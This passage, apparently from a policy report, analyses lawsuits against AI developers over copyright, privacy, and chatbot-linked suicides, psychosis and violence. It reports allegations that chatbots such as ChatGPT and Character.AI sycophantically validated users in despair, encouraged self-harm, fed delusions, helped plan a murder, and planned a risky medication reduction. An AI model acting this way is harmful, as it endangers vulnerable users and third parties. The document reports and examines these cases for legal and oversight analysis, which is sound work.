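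Meta's victory was narrow. The thirteen authors who sued had hoped to represent everyone whose books Meta used, but Meta asked for a ruling on their individual claims first. This spared Meta the expense of fighting a class action, but it also means that the judgment binds only those thirteen and any other author can still sue. The ruling also left open a claim that Meta distributed the books by using file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file to other people while still downloading the rest.

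The authors who sued Meta lost, but their suit revealed more about its decisions than many successful suits do. Meta first wanted to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Some publishers didn't reply, and only one proposed a price. Most publishers turned out not to own the right to license books for training, because individual authors held that right. Meanwhile, in October 2022, Meta had downloaded Library Genesis to see whether its books were useful. In spring 2023, after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, Meta decided to train on them. Its staff confirmed that the library held most of the books certain publishers could have licensed, and Meta then gave up on licensing. In early 2024 it downloaded an even larger collection.

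These facts show who decided, what the alternatives were, and how the company weighed legal risk against speed. A regulator would want to know the same things about a decision to release a dangerous model.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times case, which led to the fight over users' chats, began in December 2023. Other news organizations and authors have related claims in the same court. The central question is whether training on the articles was fair use. Motions for summary judgment on that question were still pending in early November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

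The plaintiffs say the companies infringed 10.8 million works. If all of them qualified for statutory damages, the minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion, more than five times what Anthropic is paying.

The US government has sided with the developers, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The judge doesn't have to agree, and the plaintiffs can continue without the government's support. If the Justice Department were the only party able to enforce copyright, there would probably be no case. Whether that would be a loss depends on who is right about fair use, because private plaintiffs can pursue a bad claim as persistently as a good one.

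Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft asked for judgment on similar grounds. The news organizations answered that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. OpenAI accused the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday." It published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use, by library associations, law professors, an investment firm and others, but mentioned none of the briefs on the other side.

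The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief that supports neither side. It argues that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and repeating their contents in ChatGPT's answers probably isn't. This distinction is sensible, because a reader who gets the substance of an article from a chatbot may never visit the newspaper's site. It would also focus lawsuits on something developers can change without retraining a model.

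### Who gains from licensing

Chhabria dismissed the argument that copyright liability would stop AI development. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. The $100 million it once considered spending on licenses is about 0.02% of the lower figure. If the books are as necessary as developers say, he wrote, the companies will find a way to pay for them. Payment would also serve the purpose of copyright by preserving the incentive to write new books, which future models will need too.

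The opposing view is that licensing would protect the companies that can already afford it. Alsup noted that a model needs hundreds of thousands of books even when books are a small part of its training data. At $15 a copy, a university or a startup could buy and scan 300,000 used books for $4.5 million. At $3,000 each, the same books would cost $900 million, and only a handful of companies could pay. Negotiation is also expensive. No organization can license training rights on behalf of all authors, and publishers that hold the rights often hold them for only one region. Anthropic argued that making so many deals would cost more than the books were worth to it, and Alsup thought the evidence could support either side.

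The $3,000 figure exaggerates the danger, though. Faisal describes it as the first price that a court has recognized for training data, but it compensates owners for piracy, and Alsup had ruled that the training itself required no payment. A real license might cost far less. It could also be a share of revenue, which would cost little for a developer that earns nothing, but someone would need the authority to grant such a license for millions of authors. OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies best able to pay, are also fighting hard to avoid paying. If licensing mainly protected them from competitors, they might resist it less, although they may value free data more than that protection.

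For now, developers have only a weak legal reason to license books. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the claim that authors are entitled to fees for training itself, and Alsup approved of buying used copies. Some companies have signed licenses anyway. Alsup noted that another large technology company reached a deal with a major publisher soon after Turvey let his own talks lapse. Developers would have a much stronger reason to license if courts accepted the market dilution theory, because buying a secondhand copy would no longer be enough.

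Licenses might modestly help oversight by creating records of the works used to train a model, which an outsider could later request. But the fees would compensate copyright owners for their work, and paying all of them would not make a developer more likely to test its models well.

### What the suits do to openness about data

Copyright suits have revealed much about where training data came from, but they also give developers a reason to disclose less in future. If a company publishes a list of its datasets, every author whose work is in them can learn whom to sue, and the damages could far exceed any cost of withholding the list. Books3 is the smallest of Anthropic's three pirated collections, yet at $750 a book, its 196,640 titles could cost a developer up to $147 million if all the owners had registered their copyrights in time.

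Anthropic was guarded even in court. It gave the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing what its training data contained, then took it back. When they asked what other copies it had made from its library, it replied that the request was too broad. Some filings in the case remained sealed until January 2026, months after the settlement.

Fair use is a partial remedy, because the defendant has to prove it. Alsup held it against Anthropic that the evidence had gaps, and refused to approve copies the company might have made for purposes other than training. A developer that wants to rely on fair use therefore has to tell the judge what it copied and why. It doesn't have to tell the public, and a settlement can end the case before the judge finds out.

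Secrecy of this kind does harm well beyond publishing. A researcher may want to know whether a model was trained on the questions in a safety test, or how much of its training data concerned dangerous viruses. Answering either question requires the same information about training data that a copyright lawyer would use to find plaintiffs. A law that made developers publish their sources would help the researcher, but as long as statutory damages are so high, companies will resist it for reasons unrelated to safety.

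The suits have also influenced the products in one narrow respect. Developers have worked to stop their models from reproducing their training text. Meta trained Llama not to do so, and Anthropic put filters between Claude and its users. The absence of copied text in the output counted in both companies' favor in court. Liability is supposed to encourage precautions like this one, which is technical, can be measured by experts on both sides, and leaves the company that takes it better off.

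The experts in the Meta case tested Llama much as safety researchers test models, by writing prompts meant to get around its training. They were checking whether it would reproduce passages from thirteen authors' books. The same method could have shown whether Llama would explain how to make a weapon or encourage a user's suicidal thoughts, but neither side had any reason to test for that.

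## Privacy suits against AI developers

A privacy violation often does each person little harm but affects millions. Someone whose photograph enters a face recognition database, or whose chats help to train a new model, may never find out and would struggle to name a loss in dollars. A class action can pool small losses, but that doesn't help if nobody can measure them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws*, a law firm's guide for companies, describes how a court threw out a suit under a California law against misleading discounts because no method of calculating the customers' loss worked.

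Privacy lawyers therefore prefer laws that offer statutory damages. Privacy suits are a modest share of AI litigation. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI and classified about 9% as data protection disputes. Individuals relied on data protection laws in 28% of the cases they brought.

### The Illinois biometric law

The best known of these laws is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), which covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person. It may not sell the data, and usually needs consent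 to share it. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees, and can ask for an injunction.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a suit over a theme park that had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for his season pass. The court held that a violation of the state's biometric privacy law is itself an injury, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove further harm.

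Four years later, the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* greatly increased the possible damages. Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle and had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a computer. White Castle argued that she had sued too late, because any claim arose with her first scan after the law took effect in 2008. The court ruled that each scan, and each transmission of a scan to an outside vendor, was a separate violation.

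If an employee who never signed a release scans a finger once a day, 250 days a year, for four years, and the system sends each scan to a vendor, there are 1,000 scans and 1,000 transmissions. At $1,000 each, the employer could owe the employee $2 million, or $10 million if it acted recklessly. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 workers, about $1.8 million each. The court replied that judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law. A dissenting justice objected that employees would profit from keeping quiet; in the example above, each day of waiting could add another $2,000 to the claim.

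The legislature amended the law in August 2024. A person can now recover at most once for repeated collection of the same fingerprint by the same method, and at most once for its repeated disclosure to the same recipient. The employee in the example could claim $2,000 for negligent violations, or $10,000 for reckless ones. If 500 colleagues had the same claim, the employer's potential liability for negligence would fall from $1 billion to $1 million.

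In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the 2024 amendment of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) to pending cases and treated the act's fixed sums as a ceiling on damages, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that lawyers expect the ruling to lower settlements.

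The old rule is hard to defend on economic grounds. If an unauthorized fingerprint record does $10 of harm, an award of $1,000 is right for a company that expects to pay for one violation in a hundred. An award of $2 million would make sense only if companies almost never paid, and by 2023 suits under the law were common. But the amendment weakens deterrence, because once a company has scanned an employee without consent, further scans of that employee add nothing to the damages. After that, only new employees or the threat of an injunction give the company a legal reason to start asking for consent.

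### Two suits against Clearview AI

Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from public websites and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links that may reveal a name, friends or political views. The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. Wainer reports in *Take It at Face Value* that Clearview had licensed its app to about 2,200 customers, including police forces, companies and individuals.

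The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview in Illinois that May, asking for an injunction. Some of the groups worked with survivors of domestic violence, undocumented immigrants and sex workers, who could be in danger if the wrong person identified them. The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, signed in 2022, pays the plaintiffs nothing beyond $250,000 for their lawyers. It permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals access to the database anywhere in the United States, although the suit was based only on Illinois law. Clearview also may not serve police or other state and local agencies in Illinois for five years. Illinois residents can block their faces from search results, but they must upload a photograph to do so.

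The settlement does much less to limit the data Clearview holds. Clearview agreed to delete its old faceprints, but it can create them again while it works under the Illinois law's exemption for government contractors. The plaintiffs acknowledged that it would recreate them or already had. It can also keep selling to federal agencies and to police in other states. The settlement therefore protects a woman hiding from a former partner but does very little for someone worried about police surveillance.

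Other plaintiffs brought a class action seeking money for nearly everyone whose face had appeared online, which Judge Hamilton (2026) recounts in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. A first round of talks failed because Clearview couldn't afford a large payment. The mediator, a retired judge, said it couldn't pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The lawyers then negotiated a settlement that put no new limits on Clearview's business but promised the class a payment equivalent to 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation. The class would receive the payment if Clearview listed its shares or found a buyer. Otherwise, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

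Biometric Update estimates that $31 million would be left for the class after payments to the lawyers and named plaintiffs. Even if only a million people claimed, they would receive an average of $31 each.

None of the eight original class representatives agreed to these terms. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had suggested settling for an injunction alone, suing Clearview's customers, or continuing the case until the company went bankrupt. The lead lawyers replaced the eight with four people who accepted the deal. This replacement clearly illustrates Coffee's description of the class action lawyer as an entrepreneur who finds clients to fit the case.

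Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the settlement because it was of speculative value and did not restrain Clearview. Two class members objected that their payment would depend on the company continuing and expanding the conduct they had sued over. Public Citizen, the consumer group that represented them, argued that the deal effectively made class members endorse that conduct. The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, partly because the ACLU had already won limits on private sales. That earlier win made it easier for the class lawyers to settle for money alone.

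The federal appeals court for Illinois overturned the approval in July 2026 for a narrower reason, which was that nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who would get the smallest share. Illinois residents were to receive ten shares each of the settlement fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The court saw nothing inherently wrong with the stake or with the lack of an injunction, so the parties could return with a similar deal. It thought winning an injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, which might have used up Clearview's money.

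Giving up 23% of a company is a severe penalty. A plaintiffs' lawyer told the trial judge that Google had settled similar claims for 0.1% of its value and Meta for 1%. The founders of another face recognition startup would have reason to take notice. But under the deal, class members and their lawyers would also gain if Clearview scanned more faces and found more customers. Polinsky's point that nobody can collect more than a violator owns applies to many AI startups. When the defendant is poor, an order to stop is worth more to the public than a large award, and only the nonprofits insisted on such an order in this case.

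### Wiretap laws and conversations with machines

The Illinois law covers voiceprints but not what people say. Lawyers have turned to wiretap statutes to sue over conversations, especially the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. It requires the consent of all parties before anyone listens in on or records a confidential conversation, and allows statutory damages of $5,000 per violation.

A participant generally can't wiretap their own conversation, so many of these suits depend on whether an AI company is a participant's tool or a third party. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal judge treated the supplier of a website's recording software as an extension of the website, much like a tape recorder. *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) took the opposite approach. Google's AI transcribed calls to companies such as Verizon and suggested replies to their staff. The judge let the callers' suit proceed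 because Google was allegedly capable of using the calls to improve its own models, whether or not it did so. Later that year, another judge allowed a similar claim by a woman who had phoned Domino's to order a pizza and reached an AI assistant run by ConverseNow.

The same question arises when software takes notes at a meeting. In August 2025 a man sued Otter.ai, a transcription company, over a video call he had joined without an Otter account. He claimed that the company had recorded him without his consent and used such recordings to train its models.

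The approach in *Ambriz* could be useful for oversight because it gives vendors a reason to make themselves unable to train on their customers' calls, through their contracts and the design of their systems. Outsiders can check at least the contracts. The tape recorder approach gives vendors less reason to do this. But *Ambriz* also exposes vendors that never used any calls to liability of $5,000 per caller, which can quickly become a large sum.

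Judge Chhabria, who had ruled for Meta in the authors' case, called the California law "a total mess" in October 2025 and urged the legislature to rewrite it. He ruled for an eating disorder clinic whose website had shared a visitor's activity with Meta, reasoning that Meta had not read the information while it was in transit. Some claims also fail in federal court because the plaintiff can't show the concrete injury that *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) requires. A company can't easily tell from these rulings what it must do, and that uncertainty alone may be enough for a plaintiff's lawyer to win a settlement.

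The California law has produced at least one large verdict. Flo Health makes an app in which women record their periods and pregnancies. Meta's software inside the app sent some of this information to Meta. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on or recorded the users without their consent. Meta had argued that its terms forbade app makers from sending it such data. Google and Flo, the other main defendants, had agreed to settle for $48 million and $8 million. The jury didn't set damages, but at $5,000 per user, a million users would be owed $5 billion.

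The Wall Street Journal reported the practice in February 2019 and Flo then ended it, so the suit neither discovered nor stopped it. The Federal Trade Commission settled with Flo in 2021 without a fine. Most of the penalty therefore came from private plaintiffs' suit, more than six years after the conduct ended. The verdict matters for AI developers because many are in Meta's position, with models that run inside other companies' apps and receive whatever users type. Meta's terms did not protect the company.

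### Children's chats with ChatGPT

On October 13, 2026, a parent sued OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) describes a proposed class of everyone in the United States who accepted ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then used it, going back to November 2022. The family alleges that OpenAI elicited health details, photographs and voice recordings from children and used them to train its models without valid parental consent.

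The family relies on California laws that limit what minors can agree to. Under one, a company can't accept a child's assurance that a parent has consented as actual consent. Another prevents minors from making certain contracts about property they don't possess, and the family argues that this makes ChatGPT's terms void from the start. If so, the clause requiring private arbitration, which would probably block a class action, is void too. The plaintiffs say they are the first to ask California courts to apply these laws to an AI company.

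The plaintiffs want whatever OpenAI gained from the data and are not relying on a fixed sum per violation. Their claim includes "an equity stake in OpenAI, or the cash value thereof," divided according to how much text each child supplied. Their lawyers argue by analogy that if a thief makes wine from stolen grapes, the victim can claim the value of the wine. OpenAI, unlike Clearview, can pay in cash, so the stake is a way to measure its gain rather than a substitute for cash. If a court traced 0.01% of the value of a $1 trillion company to the children's chats, the award would be $100 million. But there is no accepted method for tracing a model's value to particular conversations.

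The remedies that Bot Mutiny lists do not include deleting the data or retraining the models. The most useful remedy for other families may be a declaration that OpenAI's way of obtaining parental consent is ineffective, since the company would then have to change how children sign up. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the next day, also accusing it of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states can seek changes to the product without showing what any child's data was worth.

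### Better practices or better paperwork

The strongest evidence that private suits changed a company's practices comes from Facebook. Users sued in Illinois in 2015 over a feature that recognized faces in photographs, and the company eventually settled for $650 million. In November 2021, the year a judge approved the settlement, Facebook shut down the feature worldwide and promised to delete more than a billion people's faceprints. Facebook was also under other pressure, and it cited uncertainty about future regulation. But Texas has had a similar law since 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce, and the state didn't bring its first suit under that law until 2022, after the feature was gone. Texas recovered $1.4 billion, more than twice as much as the private plaintiffs.

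Hamilton notes that Clearview also extended its opt-out program beyond Illinois, or left a state, when new biometric laws required it. According to Cothron, White Castle first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the Illinois law took effect. By then many other employers had been sued, which suggests that the lawsuits had more influence than the statute alone.

Critics can point to the case against Apple over how its Photos app groups a user's own pictures by face. Apple could owe up to $32.5 billion, according to *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026). In September a judge held that the face data counts as Apple's even when it is encrypted in the cloud, but removed one of three groups from the class action, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). Samsung won a similar case because users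 had not plausibly alleged that it had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. The Samsung ruling gives companies a legal reason to leave data on the user's device, but the Apple ruling gives them less legal reason to encrypt what they do collect.

Apple could owe more than 600 times the value of the Clearview stake, although sorting a person's photos is far less invasive than helping a stranger identify that person. When the law sets a fixed sum per person, the penalty depends on how many people use the product, and lawyers' interest in suing depends on whether its maker can pay, so neither has much to do with how dangerous the product is.

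Compliance can also be superficial. An employer can satisfy the Illinois law and keep its fingerprint scanner by giving every new worker a consent form, which a worker who needs the job will sign. Other companies avoid the state, as Sony did when it declined to sell its robot dog Aibo in Illinois. The suits seem to have done the most good where companies had taken data from people without their knowledge, because asking first would have been impractical or would have met with refusals. They have mostly just improved the paperwork in cases where everyone already knows about the scan and routinely agrees to it.

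### What the suits reveal about data

Privacy plaintiffs need to know what data a developer collected, how long it kept the data, who saw it and whether a model was trained on it. Answering these questions can expose parts of the business that copyright suits usually don't. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users accused OpenAI of letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If that suit reaches discovery, it could show how many chats the reviewers read and what instructions they follow. The children's suit would require evidence of how much text from minors OpenAI used in training.

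The public may see little of what these suits uncover. Clearview's finances were central to its class settlement, but only the lead lawyers and the mediator examined the confidential documents. The trial judge approved the deal without looking at the revenue statements. The Illinois law's requirement that companies publish a retention schedule is more dependable, because it applies before anyone sues.

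Consent also resolves most privacy claims, whatever the model later does with the data. A developer can obtain valid consent from every user and still train a model that gives dangerous advice. Some privacy protections make other problems harder to find. Human reviewers may be reading chats to catch users who are planning violence, and a suit over their access may cover that work as well as ordinary product research. Deleting chats quickly protects users, but it destroys the record of what a chatbot told someone who later came to harm. The New York Times case forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and a privacy suit could push it to delete chats sooner.

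## Injury and death suits over chatbots

When someone comes to harm after long conversations with a chatbot, the family's best evidence is often the saved chats, which show what the chatbot wrote. To hold the developer liable, the plaintiff in most of these suits must also prove that the chatbot is a product, that its design or warnings were defective, and that the defect caused the harm.

### What a plaintiff must prove

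Whether a chatbot is a product matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. Courts have usually refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who became gravely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the book's contents were ideas. The court suggested that software might be different. Both sides can cite that ruling in chatbot cases, because a chatbot is software but does harm through words.

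OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as a "software based service," according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google, in a separate suit, argues that product liability claims are unsuited to chatbots' changing outputs. Plaintiffs can still win if courts agree that chatbots are not products. In 2023 the Los Angeles judge in the social media cases held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims go ahead. Negligence is harder to prove, but that may help oversight because the trial then has to cover what the company knew and did.

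A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, as opposed to a fault in one copy of it. California has two tests for it, and a plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. Many other states make the plaintiff prove that a safer design was feasible.

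One alleged flaw in several suits is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. A user planning a party loses little if the chatbot praises a bad idea, but someone in despair may take agreement as confirmation that the despair is justified. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died in 2025, argues that no reasonable consumer expects a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage self-harm. That argument is persuasive for an extreme case, but for milder flattery it is hard to say what people expect from a product that has existed only since 2022. Consumers also expect less as failures become well known, so publicity about a danger can weaken the next plaintiff's case.

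The result of the risk-benefit test depends on which alternative design the jury considers. Suppose a model has 50 million users, and making it less agreeable would prevent two deaths a year. US agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, so the change is worth $26 million a year. If each user would pay $1 a year to keep the agreeable version, changing it for everyone costs $50 million a year, and the original design passes. But if the developer can prevent the same deaths by changing the model's behavior only in the 2% of conversations that show signs of distress, the cost falls to roughly $1 million, and the original design fails. The cheaper alternative requires software that can recognize distress, and the company holds most of the data on how well such software works.

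A plaintiff can also argue that the company failed to warn users of a danger that it knew about or could have discovered. Warnings cost companies little to add, and a parent deciding whether to allow the app might heed one, even though a teenager in crisis may ignore it.

Causation is probably the hardest part of these cases. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts traditionally treated it as the person's own act, for which nobody else was responsible. The Raines argue that defects in ChatGPT were a substantial factor in their son's death. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated in a 2025 interview that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had probably discussed it with ChatGPT. That estimate reflects how many people use the product and can't show how many of them would have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently. A jury has to decide whether one particular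 person would have.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional roles. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google.

The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, and George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces its arguments. The company began by arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed music, films and video games for a death, and the company wanted the same protection. It also argued that product liability does not apply to services or intangible ideas, and that it owed Setzer no legal duty.

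In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the point again. She treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about ideas in the conversations. The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* makes the decision sound more final than it was. Because Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she assumed that Garcia's account was true and did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

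Her distinction works well for age checks but less well for sycophancy. People can observe sycophancy only through the words a chatbot produces, so a company can call almost any complaint about the chatbot's behavior a complaint about ideas.

Conway also kept Google and the founders in the case. Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing Garcia, said she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. If other courts do the same, a large company could not avoid liability merely by leaving a risky product to a smaller partner. DuPont's experience with jaw implants shows the danger of extending liability too far, but Garcia accused Google of much closer involvement than DuPont had in the implants.

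In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, so other judges can adopt or ignore it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on August 26, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information he used. They want damages and an injunction requiring protections for minors.

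Their lawyers attribute the death to decisions at OpenAI. They allege that Altman moved the launch of the GPT-4o model to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. They cite press reports, including one that quotes an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

The testing method may have mattered more than the shortened schedule. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI appears to have tested GPT-4o by sending it one harmful request at a time, and the model responded safely to every request for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations, its score fell to 73.5%. More weeks of single-request testing would probably have missed the problem too. This evidence suggests that testing long conversations is a more useful lesson for other developers than allowing more time for tests.

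The second set of allegations concerns the rules that OpenAI writes for its models. In its 2022 guidelines, OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 OpenAI told it to let users "feel heard and understood," to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation." In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations. The Raines' lawyers say the son's use of ChatGPT then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April.

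The documents the lawyers quote also support a milder reading. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the lawyers describe. The 2025 rules still told the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI did loosen the rules, but the quoted text alone can't show that it did so to keep people talking. Internal messages might, if discovery produces them. Much of the evidence in this part of the complaint was already public, in press reports and OpenAI's own publications, but the suit brought it together and connected it to a death.

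OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Claims Journal, it told the court that ChatGPT directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT people around him ignored his cries for help. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

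The terms of use are a weak defense against a design claim because makers have to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI had written rules for conversations about suicide because it knew people would have them. The 100 referrals to help are a stronger defense. If the transcripts confirm them, the jury would have to decide whether the harmful answers outweighed the repeated advice to seek help.

Both sides in the Raine case have selected what outsiders can see. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted chats without context, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Unlike in many product suits, the plaintiffs wanted more of the record public than the company did.

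### The coordinated California cases

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four in Los Angeles courts and three in San Francisco. They claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide and delusions, including people with no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one judge to handle the seven suits together with the Raine case.

Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted coordination in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). His February order covered twelve suits, because more had been filed since the petition, and combined them into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Unlike a class action, coordination leaves each family with its own claim and damages. One judge manages the evidence and the common legal questions, so OpenAI doesn't have to produce the same documents twelve times or face conflicting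 rulings from different courts.

The original eight cases included five deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Two of the dead were minors, and the oldest was 48. The plaintiffs in the other three cases are alive and say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health. Four of the suits use negligence per se, a theory that treats breaking a safety law as carelessness in itself.

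OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Raine had filed months before most of the others and had the most to lose from a delay. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. In August 2026 that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team of four co-lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He said he would restructure the team if its members failed to cooperate. Sharing experts will help families who couldn't have paid for their own, but a small group of lawyers will have great influence over any general settlement.

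The proceeding had grown to 19 suits when the Lanier Law Firm announced one of the appointments in *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, the same day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law expects these four to join the proceeding.

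One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia," a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). Two other October plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say they developed psychosis after months of use and are recovering.

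If the Habib family's account is right, a rule against discussing suicide might not have helped much, because the conversations were about how to live. A filter that blocked them would be hard to design without also blocking a philosophy student's questions. Habib's father proposes the simpler precaution of barring children from using the product. A jury could consider that as an alternative design, but a ban would deprive millions of teenagers of homework help, and a judge might well see it as a question for legislators.

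Other suits don't involve self-harm. Parents have sued over a student's accidental overdose, and in October another family sued over the death of a woman with epilepsy after ChatGPT allegedly planned a reduction in her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Causation may be easier to prove in such cases, because a doctor can testify about the effects of stopping a drug with much more certainty than any expert can have about how a chatbot's words affect someone in despair.

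### Victims of users' violence

Other plaintiffs represent victims who did not use the chatbot themselves. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025).

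Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not continue alongside the state one. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal case because the state case would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling concerned the overlap between the two suits and did not establish that ChatGPT contributed to either death.

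A woman has also sued over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In November 2026, another suit alleged that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

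A duty to warn a possible victim is different from the duty to put a warning on a product. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. California made an exception in 1976 for psychotherapists, who must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the threat, while OpenAI would have to find the threats among hundreds of millions of users it does not know.

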